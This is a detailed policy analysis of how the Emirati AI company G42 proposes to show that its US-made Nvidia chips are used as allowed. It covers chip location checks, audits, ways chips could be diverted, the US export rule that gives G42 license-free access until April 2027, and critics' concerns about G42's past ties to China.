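Defenders of the Gulf projects can reply that the region still has cheap energy and governments willing to spend heavily on AI. Missiles are also a different problem from diversion, since a burned chip is of no use to China, but a strike could make diversion harder to detect. Suppose a missile destroys a hall holding 5,000 chips and the cleanup crew finds the remains of 4,800. American inspectors might be unable to visit for weeks, and they would need a reliable record of where each chip was before the strike to establish whether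 the other 200 burned or were smuggled out.

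## How G42 proposes to prove that its US chips are used as allowed

If chips went missing after a missile strike, American inspectors would want more than G42's word that the chips had burned. They would want assurance, which is evidence that an outsider can check, such as a signed record showing that each chip had responded from the same data hall an hour before the strike.

Assurance also differs from ordinary cybersecurity, which protects a company from intruders, because export controls partly govern what the company itself does. If Core42 rented computers to a barred Chinese firm, the firm would log in with a valid password without triggering a security alarm.

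The Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) is G42's set of controls for data centers that hold controlled US chips. G42 also plans a monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture (COP). The RTE mostly covers security, and the COP is supposed to provide most of the assurance that the chips are used as allowed.

### The controls in the Regulated Technology Environment

The work goes back to at least 2024. That October, Core42 announced it would use Nvidia's H100 chips in the UAE. Core42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the company had "invested heavily" for eight to 12 months in an environment that would reduce the risk of diversion, according to The National's *Nvidia H100 chip will help UAE tech sector* (2024). The RTE also has a commercial use. In The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* (2025), Core42's general counsel describes it as a "sovereign wrapper"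 that lets government clients use public cloud services while meeting local data rules.

G42 lists physical and logical access controls, staff screening, monitoring and logging, and segregation. Physical controls determine who can reach the racks, and logical controls determine who can log in to the machines and what they can do there. Someone may have one kind of access without the other, such as a technician who can enter the hall but has no account. An inspector can compare the door records with the machine logs to find errors, such as a chip logged as removed at 3 a.m. when the door records show nobody in the hall.

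Staff screening is harder for outsiders to judge, because G42 hasn't published what it looks for or what would disqualify someone. Insiders can be a risk even at an established American company. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

Monitoring and logging record who did what. These records are good evidence only if the people they might incriminate can't edit them, so it matters whether someone outside G42 receives a copy straight away. G42 hasn't said whether anyone does.

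Segregation keeps the controlled chips apart from G42's other systems. Without it, a customer cleared by Core42 only for ordinary servers might reach the controlled chips over a shared network. Segregation also makes an audit easier, since the auditor can concentrate on one part of the company.

G42 says these controls are aligned with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency. The catalog includes controls for keeping visitor records and closing the accounts of people who leave. NIST doesn't certify companies for following it, and alignment with its principles is a looser claim than compliance with a stated list of controls. G42 told CSIS in late 2024 that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 of the catalog's controls, but there are many more, and G42 hasn't published which ones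 it chose.

The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found G42's account plausible but couldn't fully verify it. They also doubted that commercial security standards, whether Emirati or American, would be enough against a determined state.

Some duties in the documents G42 showed CSIS come closer to assurance. Under its export licenses, G42 had to accept inspections, keep records and notify BIS of any noncompliance. It also had stricter identity checks for customers who train advanced models. A G42 executive complained that compliance was making its costs too high and driving customers to less strict competitors. The complaint suggests that the controls had a practical effect, but such pressures also give G42 a reason to loosen them if US officials stop monitoring it closely.

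### The plan of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a stronger system for its US chips. The central part would be a common operational picture (COP), the military term for a shared display that shows all commanders the same unit positions. G42's version would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether they are being used as authorized.

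For example, an American official might look up a serial number and find the chip's rack, the result of its last location check and the name of the customer renting it. G42 hasn't said whether officials could do this themselves. It promises only "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live display to a report every six months.

The next day Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* quotes him as saying that the COP could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. Helberg called it a voluntary pilot that might become a model for other large companies. He also said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils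 monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

Even a finished COP would not provide "total transparency", because it would cover only chips in G42's own data centers. If a trading firm in Dubai bought chips and shipped them to China, those chips would not appear on the display. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) draw a similar lesson from nuclear inspections in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. In the 1980s, international inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program partly because they relied heavily on checking particular facilities.

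### How to check where a chip is

G42 wants to verify the location of its chips but hasn't said how. The method that researchers discuss most uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to it, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

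Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers. Beijing is nearly 6,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take about 60 milliseconds, or about 40 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

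The method can show that a chip isn't in Beijing, but it can't reliably show which building the chip is in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as "relatively low precision". The area within 300 kilometers of Abu Dhabi includes Dubai and part of the Iranian coast. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several landmarks narrows the area, and that accuracy matters most near the border of a country under export controls.

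Someone could delay the replies to hide where a chip is, or use unusually fast private lines to make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. Anyone who took over a landmark could fake the measurements, so it would be better if G42 didn't run the landmarks that check its own chips. The method also can't track a chip packed in a crate, because the chip has to be switched on and connected to a network to reply.

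Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both amounts are very small compared with the price of the chips. Researchers have built a basic version of the software for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes G42's GB300s.

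Inspectors can also visit, which is one of the most reliable checks, but visits are expensive and can still fail. In the Super Micro case, the alleged smugglers filled a facility with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work, as well as read the labels. If the war kept inspectors out of Abu Dhabi, they could direct G42's staff around the hall by video. Asking staff to open a rack of the inspectors' choosing or hold up a code would make it harder to pass off a recorded or AI-generated video as live.

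Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a US embassy. If 5% of a large stock had gone missing and officials asked for 50 chips, there would be about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) that at least one of the 50 was missing. The check would be more awkward for GB300s, because several of them share a board and G42 would have to send the whole board.

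Congress may make some kind of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose among signals from the chips, inspections and attestations by the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation might be little more than a promise. Inspections could be weak too, since the bill specifies only "periodic" audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company could move the evidence before the auditors arrived unless they came at random or on very short notice.

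The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Lawmakers are considering adding the bill to the year-end defense act, and on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip export bills that his committee's members want included (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

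### Tracking the use of chips "at token level"

An unauthorized customer can use a chip that never leaves its approved location, so G42 also intends to track how customers use its clusters, with "secure token-level tracking and verification". It hasn't explained what it means by a token.

In AI, a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. If that is the meaning here, G42 would measure use by counting the tokens that each customer's models process. In computer security, a token is a digital pass that lets a user or program do something. In that case, G42 would control use by issuing a signed pass for each job, and the machines would refuse jobs without one.

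Either system would need records that nobody could change undetected. A common method is for each machine to sign its entries with a secret key and include in each one a short digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later deletes the entry for Tuesday night, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. This method reveals later changes, but it can't catch information that was wrong when it was entered, such as if Core42 registered a front company as a shipping firm.

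G42 could also use attestation, in which a machine proves what it is and which software it is running. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key, and a checker compares the result with a list of approved versions. A checker in Washington could confirm that a rack in Abu Dhabi was running the approved monitoring program unaltered, provided the key was safe inside the hardware.

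Common standards for this are still in draft. In July 2026, MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, published a proposal for repeating such checks continuously, because a machine that passes at startup may change later. The draft includes a guide for matching the checks to controls in SP 800-53, which could help G42 because its RTE already draws on that catalog. MITRE said the industry had lacked a common framework, so any system G42 builds now may need changes before outsiders can compare it with others.

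A less ambitious check would be to audit how much computing each customer gets. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for this:

*total operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips*

Suppose a customer rents a rack of 72 chips for 30 days and uses 40% of its capacity. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the customer runs about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in total. An auditor could compare that total with the bills and electricity records, which would make it hard for Core42 to hide a large customer.

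But the total doesn't show what the customer was computing. A customer could also stay under a limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the audits would work best if those companies shared information. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as work on biological weapons, may not need an unusual amount of computing.

### Which parts exist

| Part | Latest public status |
|---|---|
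| RTE | Operational by March 2026, according to the US State Department |
| COP | "Exploring" in March 2026; still under development in Avellar and Grunewald's September paper |
| Location checks | G42 intends to make them; Nvidia is developing a method |
| Cryptographic tracking | G42 intends to deploy it; no public design |

The March statuses come from a State Department statement, quoted by Bloomberg Government, about the US–UAE working group's meeting on March 26. The department acknowledged G42's progress "in building its already operational Regulated Technology Environment", which suggests that the RTE was running but G42 was still adding to it. The department described the COP as an additional mechanism that G42 and its US partners were exploring.

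In November 2025, G42 had made the COP sound further along when it wrote that its new chip licenses built on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". Perhaps it meant only that the two governments understood each other. If it meant a working system, that contradicts its February announcement, which said it intended to develop one.

When G42 welcomed its license-free access in July 2026, it mentioned "rigorous safeguards" but gave no update on the COP. By early December it still hadn't announced that the system was working.

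The US government may know more than it has published. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the Commerce Department's statement that BIS would monitor G42's compliance with the security and reporting requirements of its November 2025 chip approval. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. G42 may therefore already be giving BIS some assurance, but nobody else can tell how strong that assurance is.

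It is also unclear whether BIS requires as much for newer chips. The July rule that gave G42 license-free access, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions neither the RTE nor the COP and does not require checks on where chips are. BIS could have made a private agreement with G42. If it did not, chips that G42 bought under license in 2025 may come with stricter written conditions than those it buys without a license.

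There is no public audit of the RTE. CSIS cites a 2024 report by the news site Semafor that US defense contractors audit the G42 data centers that Microsoft operates. Their findings aren't public, and a result for those sites wouldn't necessarily apply to Core42's own. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for G42 Cloud Technology LLC* is a self-assessment in which the company answers yes-or-no questions about its controls, and an auditor would have to check the answers.

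G42 could hire an outside auditor now and publish a summary. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors for export controls in general, because BIS has too few resources to inspect everything itself. No such system exists yet. G42 would benefit more than most companies from such a system, since an accredited auditor's report would be more convincing than anything G42 could write about itself.

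### Four ways a rack of GB300s could go wrong

Suppose Core42 has a rack of 72 GB300 chips in Abu Dhabi, the RTE is running, and G42 has finished the rest of its plan. Core42 rents the rack to a shipping company.

Thieves stealing a whole rack would have to get more than a ton of equipment past guards, cameras and door controls, so they would probably need inside help. Checks on the shipping company's identity would be irrelevant to such a theft. Once the rack was removed, its chips would stop responding to the landmark, and the COP should raise an alarm within minutes. A dummy rack wouldn't hide the theft for long, because it couldn't sign the landmark's messages. But the location check couldn't track the stolen chips in transit, and it couldn't locate them afterward unless the thieves reconnected them to a landmark.

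A barred firm could use the chips without moving them. For example, an employee of the shipping company could secretly sell the company's password to a Chinese AI developer. The chips would still pass every location check, and a visiting inspector would find all 72 in place. Core42's best chance of detecting this would be in the login and usage records. The account might suddenly connect from new places, or a company that normally plans shipping routes might start training a large language model around the clock. But a careful developer could connect through a computer in the UAE and keep its use modest. G42's tracking might then record everything without raising suspicion.

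A customer that was a front from the start would be harder still to catch. The shipping company might belong to a Singapore holding company owned by the barred developer. Its password is valid, its staff are who they claim to be, and it can describe its business so that heavy use of AI looks normal. The COP would show an authorized customer making authorized use of the rack. To catch it, Core42 would have to trace the company's ownership all the way to the top. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for hidden links, but it will miss an owner who isn't in its data. Such checks usually come before a sale, so they can also miss a later change of owner. An outside auditor could at least find out whether Core42 had investigated properly or avoided awkward questions.

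The fourth failure is the theft of a model. If an American developer rented the rack instead and ran a closed model on it, a thief could copy the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The COP would show nothing wrong, since the chips and the customer would be where they should be. The RTE's ordinary security would have to stop the theft through segregation, limits on who can read the files, and alarms for large outgoing transfers. Encryption would also help, unless the thief got the key too. Speed matters more here than in the other cases because nobody can get a copied model back, whereas Core42 can cut off a barred customer.

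On paper, G42's plan is strongest against the theft of hardware, the easiest of the four failures to notice. It is weakest against customers who hide their real owners, where Washington depends most on G42's judgment. G42 could do more about hidden owners by letting an outside auditor examine a random sample of Core42's customer files, since better chip tracking won't solve that problem.

### Where the alliance's tools would help

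Some tools from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance would fit into the RTE. If the American developer used AI agents to manage its model, it could verify each one with SPIFFE/SPIRE, write a Cedar rule that let a maintenance agent restart the model but not copy its weights, and use ADR to investigate afterwards. These tools would make a model harder to steal and might expose an impostor using someone else's agent.

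They don't check where chips are or who rents them, so agents from the shipping company with the hidden owner would pass every identity check.

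## What US export rules allow G42 to buy, and until when

G42 and its cloud business, Core42, can currently receive advanced American chips in the UAE without a license, and the rule sets no limit on how many. The permission expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it, and covers only chips that go to approved recipients for approved end users.

It is less clear whether a customer who rents Core42's chips over the internet needs approval too, or what G42 would have to do to count as a "U.S. company" and keep its access after April.

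### From no licenses to license-free chips

In October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to the UAE worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle, not for G42. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the chips as well as house them. Ownership matters to G42 because if it only houses Oracle's chips, it earns rent and Oracle chooses the customers.

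G42 received its own approval on November 19. The Commerce Department authorized it to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and gave the same allowance to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The figure must refer to individual chips, because Just Security estimates that the allowance would fill a 100-megawatt data center. TNW describes it as 35,000 "systems", which could suggest racks, but at 72 chips per rack that would be about 2.5 million chips.

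By that estimate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need about 70,000 chips, twice what G42 could buy. The rest would have had to come under someone else's license, perhaps Oracle's.

The approved chips were also slow to arrive. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) was published on May 8, nearly six months after the approval. Just Security found that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by the time BIS changed the rules in July.

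### What the July rule changed for the UAE

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which American goods need a license. Effective July 10, 2026, it removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. It moved the UAE into group A:5, alongside close American allies. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status.

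On its own, the UAE's move out of D:4 would have let companies across the country buy advanced chips without a US license, because BIS in practice requires one only if the chips are going to certain D-group countries or to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS prevented this by keeping the license requirement for the UAE and exempting only the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* says the upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

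The legal basis for keeping the requirement is somewhat weak. For a less powerful class of chips, BIS rewrote the regulation to name the UAE. For the most powerful class, which includes the chips that developers use to train large models, BIS announced its policy only in the preamble, the explanatory text before a rule's legal provisions. Baker McKenzie points out this difference.

The announcement relies on a worldwide license requirement that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration has promised to rescind that rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it, but the text is still in the regulations, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. If BIS deleted it without writing the UAE into the replacement, the license requirement for the best chips could end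 for the whole country. G42's place on the list would then matter much less, because its competitors wouldn't need to be on it. BIS would probably notice the problem before deleting the rule.

The rule took effect without a public comment period. BIS expects it to eliminate about 50 license applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. The Jerusalem Post cites experts in The Wall Street Journal who thought the chip access alone could be worth billions.

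One of the reasons BIS gives in the Federal Register looks wrong, or at least badly worded. BIS credits the UAE with foreign direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion", nearly 30 times the White House's figure of $35 billion for 2023. BIS may have been counting pledges, or assets that aren't direct investment. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in American data centers. But nothing in Supplement No. 8 makes G42's access depend on the UAE making that investment.

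### Who is on the list

Supplement No. 8 approves three kinds of recipient in the UAE:

| Recipient | License-free chips | Wider license exception | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

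The wider exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), lets exporters ship many other sensitive goods without a license, including military items and some commercial satellites, if they meet conditions such as keeping records.

BIS doesn't explain why G42 and Core42 can't use STA. Perhaps they never asked, since they mainly want chips. But BIS says it gave STA to the American companies partly so they could import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their data centers, and G42 could use the same cameras in the data centers it builds. BIS also says it will judge commercial applicants for STA partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record", so it may have less confidence in G42 than in Microsoft. The omission matters little for G42's main business, because G42 can buy the chips freely and apply for a license if it needs controlled cameras.

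G42's approval may not cover all of its subsidiaries. An American company's approval extends to its subsidiaries, but the G42 entry names only Group 42 Holding Ltd, "including G42 Cloud Technology LLC". Core42 has a separate entry, which it wouldn't need if G42's approval covered the whole group. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building Stargate UAE, isn't listed. An exporter could ship chips to G42 for use in a building Khazna runs, but if Khazna itself were to receive them, it would be safer to get a license.

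The approval for government agencies is also narrow. It excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors, so the defense ministry can import chips without a license, but ADNOC, the state oil company, needs one.

As a company on the list, G42 will also have fewer mandatory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

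### Three purchases under the rule

A shipment qualifies only if the "ultimate consignee" and all end users are on the list. The ultimate consignee is the final recipient of the goods, not a broker who arranges the sale or a freight company that carries them. Egan and colleagues stress that the exporter has to check every end user, not just the buyer. So Nvidia, or whichever company ships the servers, has to ask G42 who will use the chips.

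If G42 orders chips for Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses them, G42 is the ultimate consignee and OpenAI is an end user. Both are on the list, as is Oracle, which will help operate the cluster, so the shipment needs no license until April 6. If G42's approval then lapsed, the same order would need a license because G42 would no longer be on the list. OpenAI or Oracle could avoid that requirement by buying and receiving the chips itself. Stargate UAE could therefore continue after G42's approval expired, but G42 would own less of it.

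If G42 orders a rack for ADNOC and installs it in ADNOC's own data center, the exporter still needs a license, because ADNOC receives and uses the chips and isn't on the list. The same would apply to First Abu Dhabi Bank or any other unlisted company.

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose main backers are Mubadala and G42, according to Business Recorder. But MGX isn't an approved recipient, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* confirms. BIS has said only that it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. BIS will probably approve them, but the application process lets it see who will use the chips and attach conditions. G42 couldn't avoid the license requirement by ordering the chips and passing them to MGX, because MGX would then be an unlisted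 end user.

The favorable review for MGX has no end date. If G42's approval expired in April and BIS did nothing more, G42 would have to apply for licenses without a promise of favorable review, leaving it worse off than MGX, an investment company it helped to found.

### Is a cloud customer an end user?

Most of Core42's customers use its chips remotely and never receive them. A bank, for example, might rent time on a rack that stays in Core42's data center, send its data over the internet and get the results back. The July rule doesn't mention remote customers.

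Under the export regulations, an end user is someone abroad who both receives an item and ultimately uses it. The bank uses the chips but doesn't receive them, so on a literal reading Core42 is the end user and the bank needs no approval. This reading also makes better sense of the rule, because if every cloud customer counted as an end user, Core42 could rent its license-free chips only to G42, UAE agencies and eight American companies. It seems unlikely that BIS would approve a cloud company and then bar it from serving nearly all its customers.

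BIS's treatment of China supports the literal reading. Even before July, an exporter needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere. If renting chips made a customer an end user, that requirement would already have covered a Chinese company renting them in Abu Dhabi, and BIS would have had little need for its November 2026 rule on remote access. This isn't conclusive, since agencies sometimes write a new rule just to remove doubt.

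A rental would look more like a delivery if the bank took a whole cluster for five years, put its own staff in the data hall and held the only passwords, leaving Core42 to supply little more than power and cooling. BIS could reasonably decide that the bank had received those chips. An exporter who knew about such a contract should ask BIS before shipping.

A place on the list doesn't override the separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users, whoever counts as the end user. Under a policy from May 2025, for example, an exporter may need a license if it has reason to know that the chips will train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Covington advises companies to check for this before they ship. But the policy wouldn't obviously apply to a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant in Abu Dhabi.

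Just Security argued in July that the new rule had removed limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were conditions of licenses that G42 no longer needed. The November rule restores at least part of that protection, so the retailer could no longer rent a large cluster without raising a licensing question, though a small rental might not raise one.

### When the permission expires

The approval lapses if G42 and Core42 haven't become American by April 6, 2027, though some lawyers give a different date. Egan and colleagues at the law firm Skadden give April 10. April 6 is 270 days after the rule took effect on July 10, and April 10 is 270 days after it was published on July 14. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* counts from the filing date. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds the 270 days to April 6 itself,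 evidently by mistake, which would give G42 until January 2028.

The published rule gives April 6 in both the preamble and the list. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still showed April 6 when it checked for updates on August 26, and there is no sign that BIS has issued a correction. An exporter who relied on the later date could make an unlicensed shipment on April 8.

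The expiry would stop new license-free shipments, but the rule doesn't require G42 to switch off or return the chips it already has. The main effect would be to make it harder for G42 to grow. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips to 100 megawatts, the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would need about 1.75 million chips. Even at the 500,000 a year that the two governments reportedly discussed in 2025, buying them would take three and a half years. American companies would buy many of those chips under their own approvals, but a nine-month permission is too short for G42 to plan the purchase of its share.

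The rule sets no cap, so the deadline also gives G42 a reason to buy early. It could order more chips than it has room for and store them until the buildings are ready. Nvidia's supply and G42's budget would limit this, but G42's planned location checks would not work on any stored chips that were switched off.

G42 can also ask to stay on the list. The Secretary of Commerce has to decide such requests within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant and begin listing it. G42 would need to apply by about March 2 to be reasonably sure of an answer by April 6.

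### What "U.S. company" could mean

The preamble and the list differ on what happens at the deadline. According to the preamble, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6. Under the note in the list, which has no such condition, the approval expires automatically on that date "[a]bsent subsequent notice by BIS".

The note should prevail if it conflicts with the preamble, because the note is part of the regulation and the preamble only explains it. In that case, G42 could become fully American and still lose its access if BIS did not publish a notice. BIS could also extend the approval while G42 remained entirely Emirati. BIS will probably do what the preamble implies, but G42 has no guarantee of that.

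BIS doesn't define "U.S. company" anywhere in the rule, and neither Covington nor Egan and colleagues point to a definition elsewhere. A company might count as American because of where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. Some plausible deals would pass only some of these tests:

| Possible deal | Incorporated in the US? | Headquartered in the US? | Mostly US-owned? |
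|---|---|---|---|
| Americans buy 60% of G42, which stays in Abu Dhabi | No | No | Yes |
| G42's present owners put it under a new parent company in Delaware | Parent only | Only if management moves | Probably not |
| A new US company, mostly owned by Americans, takes over G42's chips | Yes | Only if management is there | Yes |

For the large American companies on the list, BIS used headquarters as the test. If it applied the same test to G42, selling 60% of the shares wouldn't be enough. BIS didn't use the phrase "American ownership," which news reports often use to describe the condition.

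None of the three tests directly covers who decides whether to accept a doubtful customer, which is what Washington most needs to know. If American pension funds bought 60% of G42 but Sheikh Tahnoon kept most of the votes, the same people would still choose the customers. An American company that owned a smaller share but appointed the head of compliance might have more influence over that choice. BIS could specify the powers that an American owner must have, but it hasn't done so publicly.

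A sale to one of the eight listed companies might avoid the problem. If Microsoft bought control of Core42, Core42 would be a subsidiary of a listed company. As the list is worded, it would then get license-free chips and STA as well, with no expiry date. A purchase by Silver Lake, the American private equity firm that owns part of G42, wouldn't have this effect because Silver Lake isn't on the list.

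The list names Group 42 Holding and Core42, so the new company in the table's last row would need its own approval to take over their chips unless one of the listed American companies controlled it.

### The talks about an American owner

The Wall Street Journal reported in July that UAE officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a US company, with US investors owning most of it. The Jerusalem Post attributes this to several people familiar with the discussions. The summary line of the Journal's story in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) also mentions "a plan to become a U.S. company". Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, reported only that G42 was thinking of selling "some" of its shares to Americans, which could mean a minority stake.

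In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips. The options also included a new entity in the United States, according to TNW, which said G42 had made no final decision.

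G42 may raise money and sell control in a single deal, since it needs both money to build data centers and permission to fill them with US technology. A commentator in Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) describes outside capital and a possible American majority stake as the way G42 keeps its access to that technology. The commentator thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

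By early December nobody had named a buyer or announced a deal, and G42 had about four months left. That is little time to sell control of a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, especially since a buyer would want to know what BIS will accept before paying. An extension, or a new application from G42 under its current ownership, seems at least as likely as a completed sale by April.

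An American owner would give G42 a stronger political position and remove one deadline, but the government could still change the terms. Although the American companies' entries have no expiry date, BIS created them with a rule that took effect without public comment, and it could remove them the same way. TNW therefore goes too far when it argues that American ownership attracts G42 because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing" and turns a license into a property right. Just Security says the whole arrangement may be vulnerable if relations in the region shift or Washington's leadership changes.

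### The approved list and the alliance's members

BIS's rule giving G42 license-free access took effect 17 days before G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, and before Nvidia had launched it, so joining can't have earned G42 that access. G42 could still hope that membership will help it in April, but BIS hasn't listed membership in any industry group among the factors it considers.

BIS's list and the alliance's member list also overlap very little. Microsoft, Amazon and G42 are on both. OpenAI and Google are on BIS's list but, at last report, not in the alliance. OpenAI still has better terms than G42, since it can use STA and its approval doesn't expire.

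The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but Supplement No. 8 names only ten companies. At least 110 members are not named on it, though a few may qualify as subsidiaries of companies that are. Members can be absent for reasons other than distrust by BIS. Hugging Face doesn't need permission to receive chips in Abu Dhabi if it has no plans to put any there, and Nvidia sells the chips rather than receiving them. Joining the alliance would not exempt a UAE company from needing a license to receive a GB300.

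## Reasons for distrust and the replies to them

G42's American critics have four main complaints. They say that the company was too close to China, that its chairman invested in the Trump family's business before G42 got its chips, that parts of G42 grew out of a surveillance firm, and that the Gulf is the wrong place for so much computing power, whoever runs it. Each complaint needs its own answer, since removing Huawei's equipment, for example, does not address the questions about money.

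### Huawei and the Chinese investments

Until about 2024, G42 ran its data centers largely on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions. Its investment arm, 42XFund, also held about $100 million in shares of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department about G42's "active relationships with blacklisted entities", naming Huawei and the genetics company Beijing Genomics Institute. G42 replied, in a statement quoted by SpaceWar, that it had partners around the world and that such dealings were "standard practice among global technology companies". Unlike most of those companies, G42 was asking Washington to trust it with the best US chips. The Biden administration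 considered putting G42 on the Entity List.

In December 2023 G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy from American ones, as Fortune (2023) reported. Peng Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

G42's claim that it removed its Chinese hardware is the best-supported part of its defense. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei machines. Microsoft isn't a neutral witness, because it wanted the partnership to go ahead, but it would also have suffered badly if the machines had stayed.

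G42's sale of its Chinese shares is less reassuring. G42 said it had given up its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in November 2023, and 42XFund later said it had left all its Chinese investments. Then, in July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. A passive stake in ByteDance wouldn't give ByteDance any chips, so the transfer isn't dangerous in itself. But G42 had presented the sale as a break with China, and Sheikh Tahnoon remained in charge of the shares.

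CSIS also found it odd that Beijing, which has punished other countries for removing Chinese equipment, didn't complain in public. The researchers wondered whether the two governments had a private understanding. That is speculation, and China had another reason not to complain, since its non-oil trade with the UAE was worth $82 billion in 2023. The evidence is firmer that the break doesn't extend to every Emirati technology company. In February 2024 the telecoms group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, which also covered data centers.

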